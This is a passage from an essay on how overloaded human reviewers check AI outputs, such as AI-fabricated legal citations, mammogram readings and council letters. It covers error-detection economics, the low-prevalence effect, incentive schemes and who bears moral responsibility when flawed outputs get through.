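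In August, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined the lawyer and referred the matter to the state bar (Law360 Pulse, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). On 10 November, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to lift sanctions against a Californian lawyer that included legal fees and removal from the case (Muyskens, 2026, *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations*). Tougher penalties clearly haven't ended fake citations, but since more lawyers now use AI, fake citations might have been more common without those penalties. A list of cases isn't enough to tell.

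### Why a citation is easier to check than a scan

If it takes a minute to check in a database whether a cited case exists, checking all 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief would take less than half an hour. In the *Flycatcher* brief, 14 of the 60 cases were fake, so a lawyer who looked up ten at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, and would then have known to check the rest. In the first *Johnson* motion, Reeves's additions were marked as changes and all four of the citations he added were false, so looking up any one of them would have revealed the problem.

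A radiologist can't check an AI's reading of a scan against a database, as a lawyer can check a citation. To find out whether the AI has missed a bleed, they have to interpret the scan, which is the difficult part of the job. They can look carefully and still get it wrong, and it may take months or years for anyone to find out. A missed cancer therefore doesn't show that the radiologist failed to look. A non-existent case in a signed brief is much stronger evidence against the lawyer, because anyone who had looked it up would have found that it wasn't there.

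This supports a stricter personal duty for the lawyer. Under the Learned Hand formula, skipping a precaution that takes half an hour is negligent unless the expected harm is very small, and a client can lose the lawsuit over a fake case. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse when the check is short. Unlike the housing caseworkers, who can't drop families from their queue, a lawyer with only ten minutes left can delete the citations they haven't checked.

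The argument is weaker for errors that take longer to find. Several of the false citations in *Lacey* attached invented quotations to real cases, so a lawyer would have had to open each case and search for the words. Working out whether a real case supports an argument can take much longer, and competent lawyers may disagree. Manasco herself distinguished invented citations from typing errors and reasonable disputes about what an authority means. If courts expected a solicitor at an overstretched law centre to redo all of a barrister's legal reasoning, overwork would deserve more sympathy as an excuse than it does for failing to look up five case names.

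The firm is also harder to excuse because checking citations costs little. A managing partner can require a colleague to look up every citation before a document leaves the office, which would catch a fake one even when the signer is tired, junior or reluctant to question a supervisor.

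## Why review time shrinks and what would protect it

A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists in about a minute, and an opponent or judge will often spot a fake one within weeks. Most other institutions that use AI have neither such a quick check nor such a strong reason to do one.

| Reviewer | Volume | Checking one item | Who loses first if an error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | About 50 mammograms an hour | Interpreting the image, about 72 seconds | The patient |
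| Family doctor | Messages growing by over 30% a year, on one estimate | Reading the message and draft, and sometimes the medical record | The patient |
| Social worker | One or two home visits a day | Over half an hour to read the transcript of an hour's visit | The child or adult in the record |
| Insurance doctor | Over 300,000 denials in two months at Cigna | Perhaps five minutes, plus the time to get the records | The patient, who gets the bill |
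| Spanish police officer | About 20 new cases a day in Seville province | A couple of hours, and longer to question neighbours | The woman at risk |
| Lawyer | 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief | About a minute to confirm that a case exists | The client, and often the lawyer |

In every row, the person who loses first is someone other than the institution that decides how much time the reviewer gets.

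### Where AI removed work and where it moved it

In the MASAI trial, AI reduced the number of readings radiologists did by 44% because the screening programme no longer required a second reader for most mammograms. Drafting tools take over the writing, but somebody still has to check the text, now without having written it.

Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe this change in offices that use generative AI. The person who wrote a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer did the rest. Now the reviewer does more than 80%. Someone with little knowledge of a subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours correcting.

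Suppose a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review, so one reviewer could keep up with four writers. With AI, it takes half an hour to write and four hours to review. The total falls from ten hours to four and a half, but the reviewer's work on each report doubles, and a single writer can now keep eight reviewers busy.

Tate and Yang's percentages are rough estimates from an industry panel. The San Diego trial of AI-drafted replies to patients timed the work and found a much smaller shift from writing to reading, about five seconds per message. But those doctors were answering short messages and could ignore the drafts, while an office reviewer may have to deal with whatever a colleague sends.

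The shift also affects who does the reviewing. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. In the organisations they spoke to, overloaded experts burned out and left. Their replacements may be junior staff who trust AI more and sign off on its outputs faster. A company that stops hiring juniors will eventually run short of experts too.

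### What a check is worth

A check is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that an output contains an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss the error would cause and c is the cost of checking. This is the Learned Hand formula with d added, because reviewers don't catch every error.

Suppose 2% of a council's letters contain an error, a check catches 70% of errors, each uncaught error does £500 of harm, and a check costs £4. The average check prevents £7 of harm (0.02 × 0.7 × £500), so the council should do it. But if the council bears only a fifth of the harm and families bear the rest, the check saves the council £1.40 and costs it £4. Over 10,000 letters, dropping the check would leave the council £26,000 better off and the families £56,000 worse off. The council would have to bear about 57% of the harm to break even on the check.

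A council doesn't exist to make money, and its managers may care a great deal about the families, but its budget is fixed. The £4 comes out of this year's budget, while the harm may appear years later or fall on another public service.

An insurer can even gain from an error. If it wrongly refuses to pay for a $350 test under a plan it funds itself, it keeps the $350 unless someone challenges the refusal. Cigna expected few patients to appeal such refusals. By contrast, a court can fine a law firm for an error and throw out its brief.

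Requiring a signature can reduce the institution's share of the harm further. If the council can answer complaints by disciplining the caseworker who signed, its share might fall from a fifth to a tenth, and the check would save it only 70p. The caseworker now has more reason to check carefully but no more time to do it. Vicarious liability moves some of the cost back to the employer, but only when someone wins a claim.

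Reviewers can also have too little at stake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to AI and check the result, or give it to AI without checking. The worker weighs the effort against their own rewards and penalties and ignores the employer's. In one numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. The worker therefore stops checking when more checking would still benefit the employer. The worker is choosing sensibly given what they stand to gain, so automation bias is not involved.

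The model also predicts that a slight difference in how well two workers spot errors may lead one to check the AI's work and the other to pass it straight on. If real workers behave like this, checking could stop suddenly, without a gradual decline to warn a manager. But the model covers only one worker doing separate tasks, and it leaves out professional pride and loyalty to clients.

Managers can easily count finished letters, but they can't see how carefully anyone read them. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that combine tasks an employer can measure with tasks it can't. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, so an employer who needs both may do better with weak rewards or a fixed wage. Cigna's monthly scorecard counted the cases each doctor had cleared, and councils mostly counted the hours that AI notes saved. Even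 when no bonus is attached, reviewers learn from such figures what their managers notice. Dropping speed targets for people who review AI outputs would be an inexpensive first step, though it wouldn't help if the queue were too long.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are almost never there. Psychologists have found that people miss a target more often when it is rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

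The volunteers in that experiment were not experts, but experts show the effect too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so cancer remained rare in what the radiologists read. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers during normal work, more than double the rate in the later session. It suggests that rarity might explain perhaps half of the cancers that screening misses.

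The rarity of targets seems to affect how readily people say "nothing there" more than how well they can tell a target from its surroundings. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. There was no clear change in how well they distinguished targets, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects.

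Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When almost every item is clear, this feedback keeps confirming that "nothing there" is a good answer. Few people who review AI outputs get immediate feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. But the hospital radiologists didn't get it either, and they still missed many more cancers when cancer was rare.

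Boredom may be another cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If that holds outside the laboratory, shorter or more varied shifts might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious. People in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops also found checking every answer frustrating and wanted to feel that they were contributing.

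All these experiments used images or simple displays. A reviewer looking for a false sentence in a social work record has a similar job, but the effect could be larger or smaller in text.

As AI improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them. The total number of errors that get through can still fall, but it can also rise. If AI is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 0.6% of outputs go out with errors. If a better system is wrong 1% of the time but reviewers catch only 30% of its errors, 0.7% do. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people pay less attention when the algorithm is better, and the combined result can get worse.

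Rarity alone is unlikely to cause such a steep drop. In Wolfe's experiment, when targets became 50 times rarer, the share that people found fell from 93% to 70%. Once the AI is wrong less than 0.6% of the time, the public is better off than before even if reviewers catch nothing, provided that the remaining errors are no more harmful. Better AI will usually mean fewer errors overall, but the reviewer's signature will become weaker evidence that a particular output is right.

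### Why paying for accuracy gets expensive

An employer might try to keep reviewers alert by paying them for correct work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this gets more expensive as AI improves, and they call the problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer may then reasonably delay adopting better AI, use it without oversight and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

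Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of the result. In their simplest example, a reviewer who catches a share e of the AI's errors bears an effort cost of e²/2. Suppose that cost is in pounds and the employer pays R for each correct output. Effort earns the reviewer something only when the AI is wrong, so they increase it until

R × p = e

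To get a reviewer to catch 70% of errors, the employer must pay £35 an item if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and £350 if it is wrong 0.2% of the time. The effort costs the reviewer about 25p. Nearly all the money rewards the reviewer for outputs that the AI got right. Better-designed bonus schemes can slow the rise in pay as the AI improves, but Yin and colleagues show that no scheme based only on accuracy can stop it.

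Under one proposal, the employer deliberately makes some of the AI's outputs wrong and pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a £14 bonus produces the same 70% effort at an average cost of 49p an item, however good the AI is. In the proposal's simulations of data-labelling work, the method cut the budget needed for a given level of precision by roughly 70% to 80%. Those savings assume that workers respond to money exactly as the theory predicts.

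The proof also assumes that pay can't go below zero. If the employer could instead penalise each missed error, a £35 penalty would produce the same effort when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and the employer would pay out almost nothing. That helps explain why it is tempting to hold the person who signs responsible for mistakes. But the penalty also has to rise, to £350, when errors become ten times rarer, so the few reviewers who miss one would be punished more harshly. Neither a bonus nor a penalty can enable someone to check 200 letters in the time it takes to check 90.

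### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the volume | Arithmetic, but no trial | More staff or longer waits |
| Review the riskiest items | A large randomised trial in breast screening | Misses errors in items that look safe |
| Review a random sample | Basic statistics | Finds few errors directly |
| Plant test errors | Laboratory searches, with mixed results | Time spent on items that aren't real |
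| Make accepting and rejecting equally easy | An experiment with 2,784 people | Very little |
| Give explanations | Mixed, and better when they are quick to check | Reading time |
| Drop human review | Depends on the measured error rate | Rare but severe failures |

Limiting volume is the most direct way to deal with overload. The housing office in the earlier example could release only as many drafts as its caseworkers can check. Families would then wait longer, but managers would see the shortage, which unchecked letters would otherwise hide. Tate and Yang argue that organisations have to budget for good oversight, and a limit forces them to decide whether to pay for it.

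A minimum review time is a weaker substitute, because more time helps only if people spend it searching. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the problem. Filming them improved detection overall but didn't shrink the gap between rare and common targets. Showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at didn't help either.

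Choosing which items to check can save a lot of time. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers have time to check 1,000 and catch 70% of the errors they see. They would catch 14 errors in a random 1,000, but 70 in the riskiest 1,000 if those contained half of all the errors. The best evidence for this approach is MASAI, which used risk scores to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative adds that oversight takes less work when AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people know where to look. An AI that fails unpredictably is harder to supervise, even if its average accuracy is the same.

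An institution still needs to review a small random sample to estimate how many errors are in the items that look safe. Planting errors in the sample lets the institution estimate what share reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find 14 real ones in 1,000 random items, the true number of real errors is probably about 20.

Planting errors may also improve detection. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters. They mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment with 32 students, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. In another, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the planted letter,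 rather than searching more thoroughly. An office that planted only misspelled names might therefore make its reviewers better at finding misspelled names but not other errors.

The extra displays also made up a quarter of the total. At that rate, a reviewer with time for 100 items a day would see only 75 real ones and would catch about 17% fewer real errors, despite being better at spotting them. With the same improvement in detection, planting errors helps reviewers catch more real ones only if it takes up less than about 10% of their time. An office whose reviewers are already behind should plant errors sparingly, and mainly to measure how well its checks work. It must also ensure that a planted error never reaches a patient or a court.

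Airports already do something similar. Many countries require software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. Evidence from other work is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, though this is a demanding comparison because a second reader doubles the work.

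Higher rewards for finding rare targets can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding targets, although how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward.

Institutions should make rejecting a recommendation as easy as accepting it, as the Home Office could in IPIC. The change requires so few resources that they shouldn't wait for more research. It removes a reason to approve a bad recommendation but doesn't help reviewers notice that the recommendation is bad.

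Explanations are less dependable. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found they reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check the result carefully. A page of reasoning about why a family doesn't qualify for housing may take as long to check as the file. If each sentence of a social work note linked to the matching moment in the recording, a reviewer could follow a link in seconds, though the links wouldn't show what the note had left out.

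How a tool helps reviewers may affect their vigilance long after they start using it. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both. Spatola later wrote that tools built for immediate speed, particularly those that gave direct answers, made people more reliant on them over time. When such a tool gave wrong guidance, people were worse at detecting even obvious errors. A short pilot could easily record the faster work but end before anyone noticed the loss of vigilance. Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use.

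One way to keep reviewers thinking is to have them record their own view before they see the AI's, as some radiologists do. That gives up much of the time the AI saves, so it makes most sense for decisions where an error would do serious harm.

For some outputs, it is best to stop review altogether. If the error rate for the council's letters fell from 2% to 0.5%, a £4 check would prevent only £1.75 of harm. Review could even introduce more errors than it fixed. Catching 70% of the errors would fix 35 letters in every 10,000, but a reviewer who wrongly changed one sound letter in 100 would spoil almost 100. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon and the economist Alex Moehring question the common assumption that people and AI together always do better than either alone.

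However, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains may hide rare but severe failures. At the same 0.5% error rate, if a mistake in a letter would do £20,000 of harm, checking the letter prevents an average of £70 of harm. The council should therefore keep reviewing housing refusals even if it lets appointment reminders go out unchecked. It should also tell people which letters nobody has read, so they know to look for mistakes themselves.

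## When an overloaded reviewer is to blame

In the housing office with two caseworkers and 200 AI drafts a day, about six flawed letters go out every day. Suppose one of them wrongly refuses a family a home, and a caseworker approved it without opening the file. The caseworker would probably say that nobody could have checked that many letters. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. People are to blame for failing to do something only if they had a fair opportunity to do it.
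2. The caseworker didn't have time to check the letters properly.
3. So the caseworker isn't to blame for missing the error in this letter.

This argument excuses many overloaded reviewers, but it has a gap that leaves others without an excuse.

### A fair opportunity

We don't blame a lifeguard for failing to reach two swimmers at opposite ends of a beach at once. In *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, Brink and Nelkin (2013) build a general theory on that intuition. They argue that blame and punishment presuppose a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. To have that opportunity, a person must be able to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act on them, and the situation must leave them room to use those abilities. Brink and Nelkin think moral philosophers tend to study the abilities and neglect the situation.

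Overload can leave reviewers with too little time to check an output and make them less able to notice errors. A caseworker with three minutes for an eight-minute check can't complete it properly, and one who has already read 80 letters may be too tired to notice that an income figure looks odd.

The theory also separates a bad attitude from accountability for a particular wrong. A caseworker who doesn't care about the families may deserve to be thought less of, but isn't accountable for an error they had no chance to find.

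In *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, Husak (2025) objects that Brink's version of the theory can't explain why ignorance of wrongdoing matters. For example, a new caseworker whose colleagues all approve most letters unread may sincerely believe that this is the job. The caseworker could have opened the file, but seems less to blame than someone who knew that approving letters unread was wrong. If Husak is right, the theory is incomplete, and adding the missing part would excuse more reviewers.

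The caseworker's earlier choices are a stronger reason for blame. A driver who has fallen asleep can't steer, but could have stopped to rest an hour earlier. Likewise, a caseworker with no time left at four o'clock may have had a chance that morning to put the most important letters first or warn the manager.

### Every letter or this letter

The two caseworkers can properly check only 90 of the 200 letters, but they could have checked any one of them, including the family's. The argument for excusing the caseworker equates being unable to check every letter with being unable to check the family's.

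Suppose that 40 of the day's 200 letters refuse housing and the rest confirm appointments or ask for documents. Checking every refusal takes 320 of the 720 minutes available, which leaves time to check another 50 letters. Caseworkers who checked letters in order of arrival, and ran out of time before they reached the family's refusal, had a fair opportunity to do better. They were at fault for choosing badly which letters to read, but that is less serious than ignoring an error on the screen. If the manager had told them to work in order of arrival, most of the fault is the manager's.

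Suppose that all 200 letters are refusals and nothing suggests which ones are wrong. Each letter has a 45% chance of getting a check. A check catches 80% of flaws, so the reviewer has a 36% chance of stopping a flawed letter. If the family's letter was one of the 110 that nobody had time to read, the lack of time fully excuses the reviewer.

A caseworker who did check the letter may also have missed the flaw without being careless. The council would need to know how the caseworker had spent the day to blame them fairly.

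### Signing for a check that never happened

Suppose the button that releases each letter reads "I have checked this letter against the file". A caseworker who clicks it for 110 unread letters makes 110 false statements. A lack of time explains why they didn't read the letters, but not why they said they had checked them. So the caseworker can be to blame for signing off on a letter even if they aren't to blame for missing an error in it.

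The false statement does additional harm by hiding the staff shortage from anyone who looks at the records, and it may persuade the family that someone considered their case. The manager who set the workload is unlikely to be fooled, since two people can't read 200 files in a day, so the signature mainly misleads people outside the institution. Similarly, Cigna had scorecards showing how many denials its doctors were signing.

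Sometimes the software gives the reviewer no honest option. If the only buttons are "checked" and "rejected", a caseworker can't truthfully release a letter they haven't read. Adding a third button, "sent without a check", would cost very little. A council that knew about the problem and refused to add one would share the blame for letters falsely marked "checked".

The caseworker might still say, "I had no choice." In *Designing Responsibility*, a study of failures in large organisations, Thompson (2017) advises against taking officials literally when they say this. They usually mean that they didn't choose the options in front of them. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for the decision, but praise or blame must take account of what was realistically possible.

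### Refusing, reporting or carrying on

Instead of approving letters unread, a caseworker could refuse to release them or tell a manager about the problem. The case for holding individual reviewers responsible rests mainly on these options. Doctors, lawyers and social workers accept a role that comes with standards, and the public trusts them partly because they are supposed to keep to those standards even when an employer makes it difficult. They are also the last people who can protect the person affected. A family waiting for a home can't see the queue or the budget, and gains nothing if everyone who handled its letter had a good excuse. The High Court judges in the Haringey case reasoned similarly when they said that professional standards could matter even more in an overstretched charity.

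Thompson also rejects the common excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excused one caseworker, it would also excuse every colleague who would have clicked instead, and nobody would be responsible.

But a caseworker on a temporary contract may lose their job for refusing, while the manager who set the target risks much less by insisting. The manager might also pass the letters to a more compliant colleague.

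Holding letters back also harms the people waiting for them. If the caseworkers stop at 90 letters a day, another 110 join the backlog, which delays more than 100 correct decisions to stop five or six wrong ones. After four weeks the backlog is 2,200 letters, and a new one would wait almost five weeks for its turn. If the letters are refusals of housing, a delay may be much better than a mistake. If they are offers of a room for a family tonight, sending them unread may be the right thing to do. A caseworker who does so has a justification, which is stronger than an excuse because it means they didn't act wrongly. They would still have no justification for recording that they had checked the letters.

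Reporting an overload is usually easier than refusing the work. A reviewer can write "We can check 90 letters a day and you are sending us 200" in five minutes, without delaying anyone's letter. The email also makes it hard for the manager to claim ignorance later. A reviewer who depends on that manager for shifts or a reference may be afraid to send it, and a manager who punishes such emails takes on much of the blame for problems that go unreported. But where reporting is safe, a reviewer who never mentions the overload has a weaker excuse than one who does.

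Being the last person who can stop an error also doesn't make a reviewer better at finding it. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, Rattan (2025), writing as an adviser to Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and dentists, argues that treating clinicians' sign-off as the ultimate safeguard against AI errors overestimates their reliability. Clinicians already make mistakes because of stress, fatigue and workload. Rattan still considers them essential for now, because AI can't fully understand what patients value. Relying on reviewers as the last protection is a reason to give them enough time.

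### What the institution could foresee

The council chose the software, the number of drafts and the number of staff. It had months to make those choices, far longer than the minutes the caseworker had to decide about a letter. By the standard of fair opportunity, the council's managers are therefore easier to blame than the caseworker.

They couldn't have known which family would get a wrong letter, but they could have predicted about 32 flawed letters a week. That is enough to hold them responsible under Thompson's argument that executives needn't have foreseen a subordinate's specific mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson's example is pressure to finish a job quickly, which predictably makes people cut corners on safety.

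The institution also benefits from the speed. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes that when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should fall mainly on people who had control at an earlier stage and expected to gain. The council meets both conditions. A caseworker on a fixed salary gains little when the daily total rises from 60 letters to 200.

Not every error is the institution's fault. The council would have a good defence if it had limited the drafts to 60 a day and regularly audited a sample, and a caseworker with plenty of time had still approved letters unread.

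Workers tend to blame those above them when nobody has checked an AI's output. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey by TRADESAFE, an American supplier of safety equipment, of 514 people in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Respondents read about a mistake in a workplace safety procedure that led to a serious injury. The researchers randomly varied whether a person had written the procedure, AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it without review.

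| How the procedure was produced | Blamed company leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI draft, no review | 56% |
| Written by a person | 49% |
| AI draft, reviewed | 39% |

Only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the unreviewed draft. A review cut the share blaming leadership or the safety department by 17 percentage points. Some of that blame presumably moved to the reviewer, although a "review" could mean anything from a careful check to a click. If blame does shift this way, a company can protect its leaders from some of it by adding a reviewer, even one without time to read the drafts.

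Company leaders were also more likely than frontline workers to think that somebody independent reviewed AI drafts at their workplace (74% against 36%). Among safety professionals, who should know, the figure was 23%. Only 18% of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents. TRADESAFE sells safety products, so it has an interest in the subject. The story also didn't test what people think of an overloaded reviewer.

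### When the institution has no money

A council could defend itself with the caseworker's argument. It has a fixed budget and can't pay for every service it would like to provide, so it isn't to blame for failing to hire the extra 2.4 caseworkers. The same reply applies. Even if the council can't afford everything, it might still have been able to afford the caseworkers, since it found the money for the software.

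It could also have released 90 drafts a day instead of 200, put the refusals first, or told families which letters nobody had read, all without hiring anyone. A shortage of money therefore excuses a long queue more than it excuses sending letters unread.

Whoever provides the money may be partly responsible for the length of the queue. If a council tells ministers that it can check 90 letters a day and they cut its grant anyway, the ministers can foresee the result at least as well as the council could. But they can foresee it only if they know about the shortage. An office that reports 200 signed letters a day looks highly productive, so false sign-offs can give both the manager and the funder an excuse.

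Ministers can in turn point to voters who don't want higher taxes. Thompson quotes a political scientist who traced responsibility back in this way and concluded that "we all have a hand in it". Thompson objects on practical grounds that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about the problem. It makes more sense to hold responsible only the people who knew, or should have known, and had the power to change something.

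### The problem of many hands

When an organisation does harm, so many people have usually contributed that it is hard to say who is responsible. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. People often respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to ask whether each person's action or omission helped cause the outcome and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance doesn't excuse someone if it was deliberate or negligent.

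In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson argues that it is a mistake to blame only the organisation, because its members are then either all guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. He does not object to fining or condemning organisations.

Examining each person's responsibility separately may still leave something unexplained. At the housing office, a tester at the developer might have skipped one kind of payslip, a finance officer might have left a post empty, a manager might have raised the daily target, and a caseworker might have skipped a file. Each lapse is small, but together they cause a family to lose its home. Braham and van Hees distinguish two ways this can happen. In a "responsibility void", people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is "fragmented", different people are responsible for different features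 of the outcome. Responsibility at the housing office looks fragmented, because the manager is responsible for how many letters went unread and the caseworker for which ones.

Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for the organisation's design. They would look for structural faults and recommend or make changes, and if they failed to, others would know whom to blame for the next disaster. They need to be both independent and well informed, but these requirements can conflict because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it. A council could appoint an auditor who reports to elected councillors rather than the housing manager, reads a sample of the letters each week, and can reduce the daily number.

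### Responsibility gaps and taking responsibility

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned that if a machine learns as it operates, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does, so nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. He called this a responsibility gap. It differs from the problem of many hands, in which many people each have a little control, because nobody has enough control to be held responsible.

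Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. Deborah Johnson argues that they result from human decisions about how to assign responsibility, not from the technology itself. Others accept that gaps exist but think they are narrower than Matthias feared. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that a gap can be tolerable if the technology does enough good.

There is less room for a responsibility gap when a person has to approve each output. The council may be unable to predict which letter the software will get wrong, but it can measure how often the software makes errors, and somebody decided to use it anyway. The idea of a gap fits best where an error can't be seen in any single output, as with a slight gender bias in social work notes, but even then the council or the developer could look for the bias across many notes.

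Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. He starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to call the death bad luck and drive on. Kiener concludes that the driver is "answerable", meaning that the parents can demand that he explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and show that he had taken care.

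Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it. A caseworker who checked the family's letter properly and still missed the flaw meets both conditions, and so may the manager and the developer. It is then hard to decide how so many people should answer. Answering is also risky for the caseworker, whose name is on the letter, because the public may hear an explanation as a confession. The caseworker could then become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, even though under Kiener's theory they are not to blame.

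He has also argued that people can take responsibility voluntarily, even after the harm has happened. He compares this to making a promise. A person who was involved in using or developing an AI system can say they will answer for the harm it did, and they then owe the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology or steps to prevent a repeat. They can't make themselves blameworthy this way, because blame requires a fault. He therefore rejects a proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do.

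The same reasoning limits what a sign-off can do. A council can make its caseworkers promise to answer for every letter they approve, but it can't make them deserve blame for errors they had no fair opportunity to catch. A caseworker who must sign to keep their job has also hardly accepted that responsibility voluntarily. The council's chief executive is in a better position to take responsibility, and has the power to reduce the workload. Unless the executive makes some such change, taking responsibility requires little of them. Thompson complains that officials often "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences.

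### Why blame doesn't have to add up to 100%

Blaming the council more need not mean blaming the caseworker less, though people often talk as if it does. With damages, a larger share for one party does mean a smaller share for the others. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) gives the example of a US judge who assigned BP 67% of the blame for an oil spill and its contractors the rest. The percentages have to add up to 100 because the victims should be compensated only once.

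Moral blame has no fixed total to divide among the people at fault. Suppose two night guards both fall asleep and miss a fire that either would have noticed in time if awake. Each is fully to blame. Someone who blamed the first guard and then learned that the second had also slept would have no reason to halve that blame. How much blame someone deserves depends on what they did, what they knew and what they could have done.

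The caseworker doesn't become less blameworthy when an inquiry finds that the developer was careless too. But the workload does reduce the caseworker's blame, because it changes what the caseworker could have done. By sending 200 letters a day, the manager took away much of the caseworker's opportunity to check them. Excusing the caseworker doesn't automatically make the manager guilty, since sometimes everyone did what they reasonably could and a flawed letter still went out.

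### The case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba

A death at an English hospital in 2011 involved no AI, but it is a hard test of these distinctions because the doctor and the hospital both made serious mistakes. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *Bawa-Garba -v- GMC* (Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty, 2018), sets out the facts, and the BBC's *The struck off doctor* adds interviews with those involved.

Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee paediatrician at Leicester Royal Infirmary who had recently returned from more than a year of maternity leave. On 18 February 2011 she volunteered to cover the children's assessment unit because the doctor who should have been there was on a course. She also had to answer urgent calls across four floors. The consultant in charge had double-booked himself and was teaching in another city. Two of the unit's three nurses were agency staff who weren't allowed to perform many procedures.

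That morning Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, arrived limp and unresponsive. Bawa-Garba diagnosed a stomach infection and dehydration, but Jack had pneumonia, which had led to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. He died that evening.

Overload excuses some of her mistakes better than others. Jack's chest X-ray was taken at about noon, but she didn't look at it until three. In between she was treating other children, including a baby who needed a lumbar puncture, and she says nobody told her the X-ray was ready. The hospital's computer system had also failed, so the results of blood tests she had ordered at 10:45 didn't reach her until about 4:15.

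When the results did arrive, she noticed the sign of infection but missed the signs of kidney failure. The system that normally highlighted abnormal results was still not working. A doctor who is used to such alerts may read unmarked numbers less carefully, but reading them was still her job.

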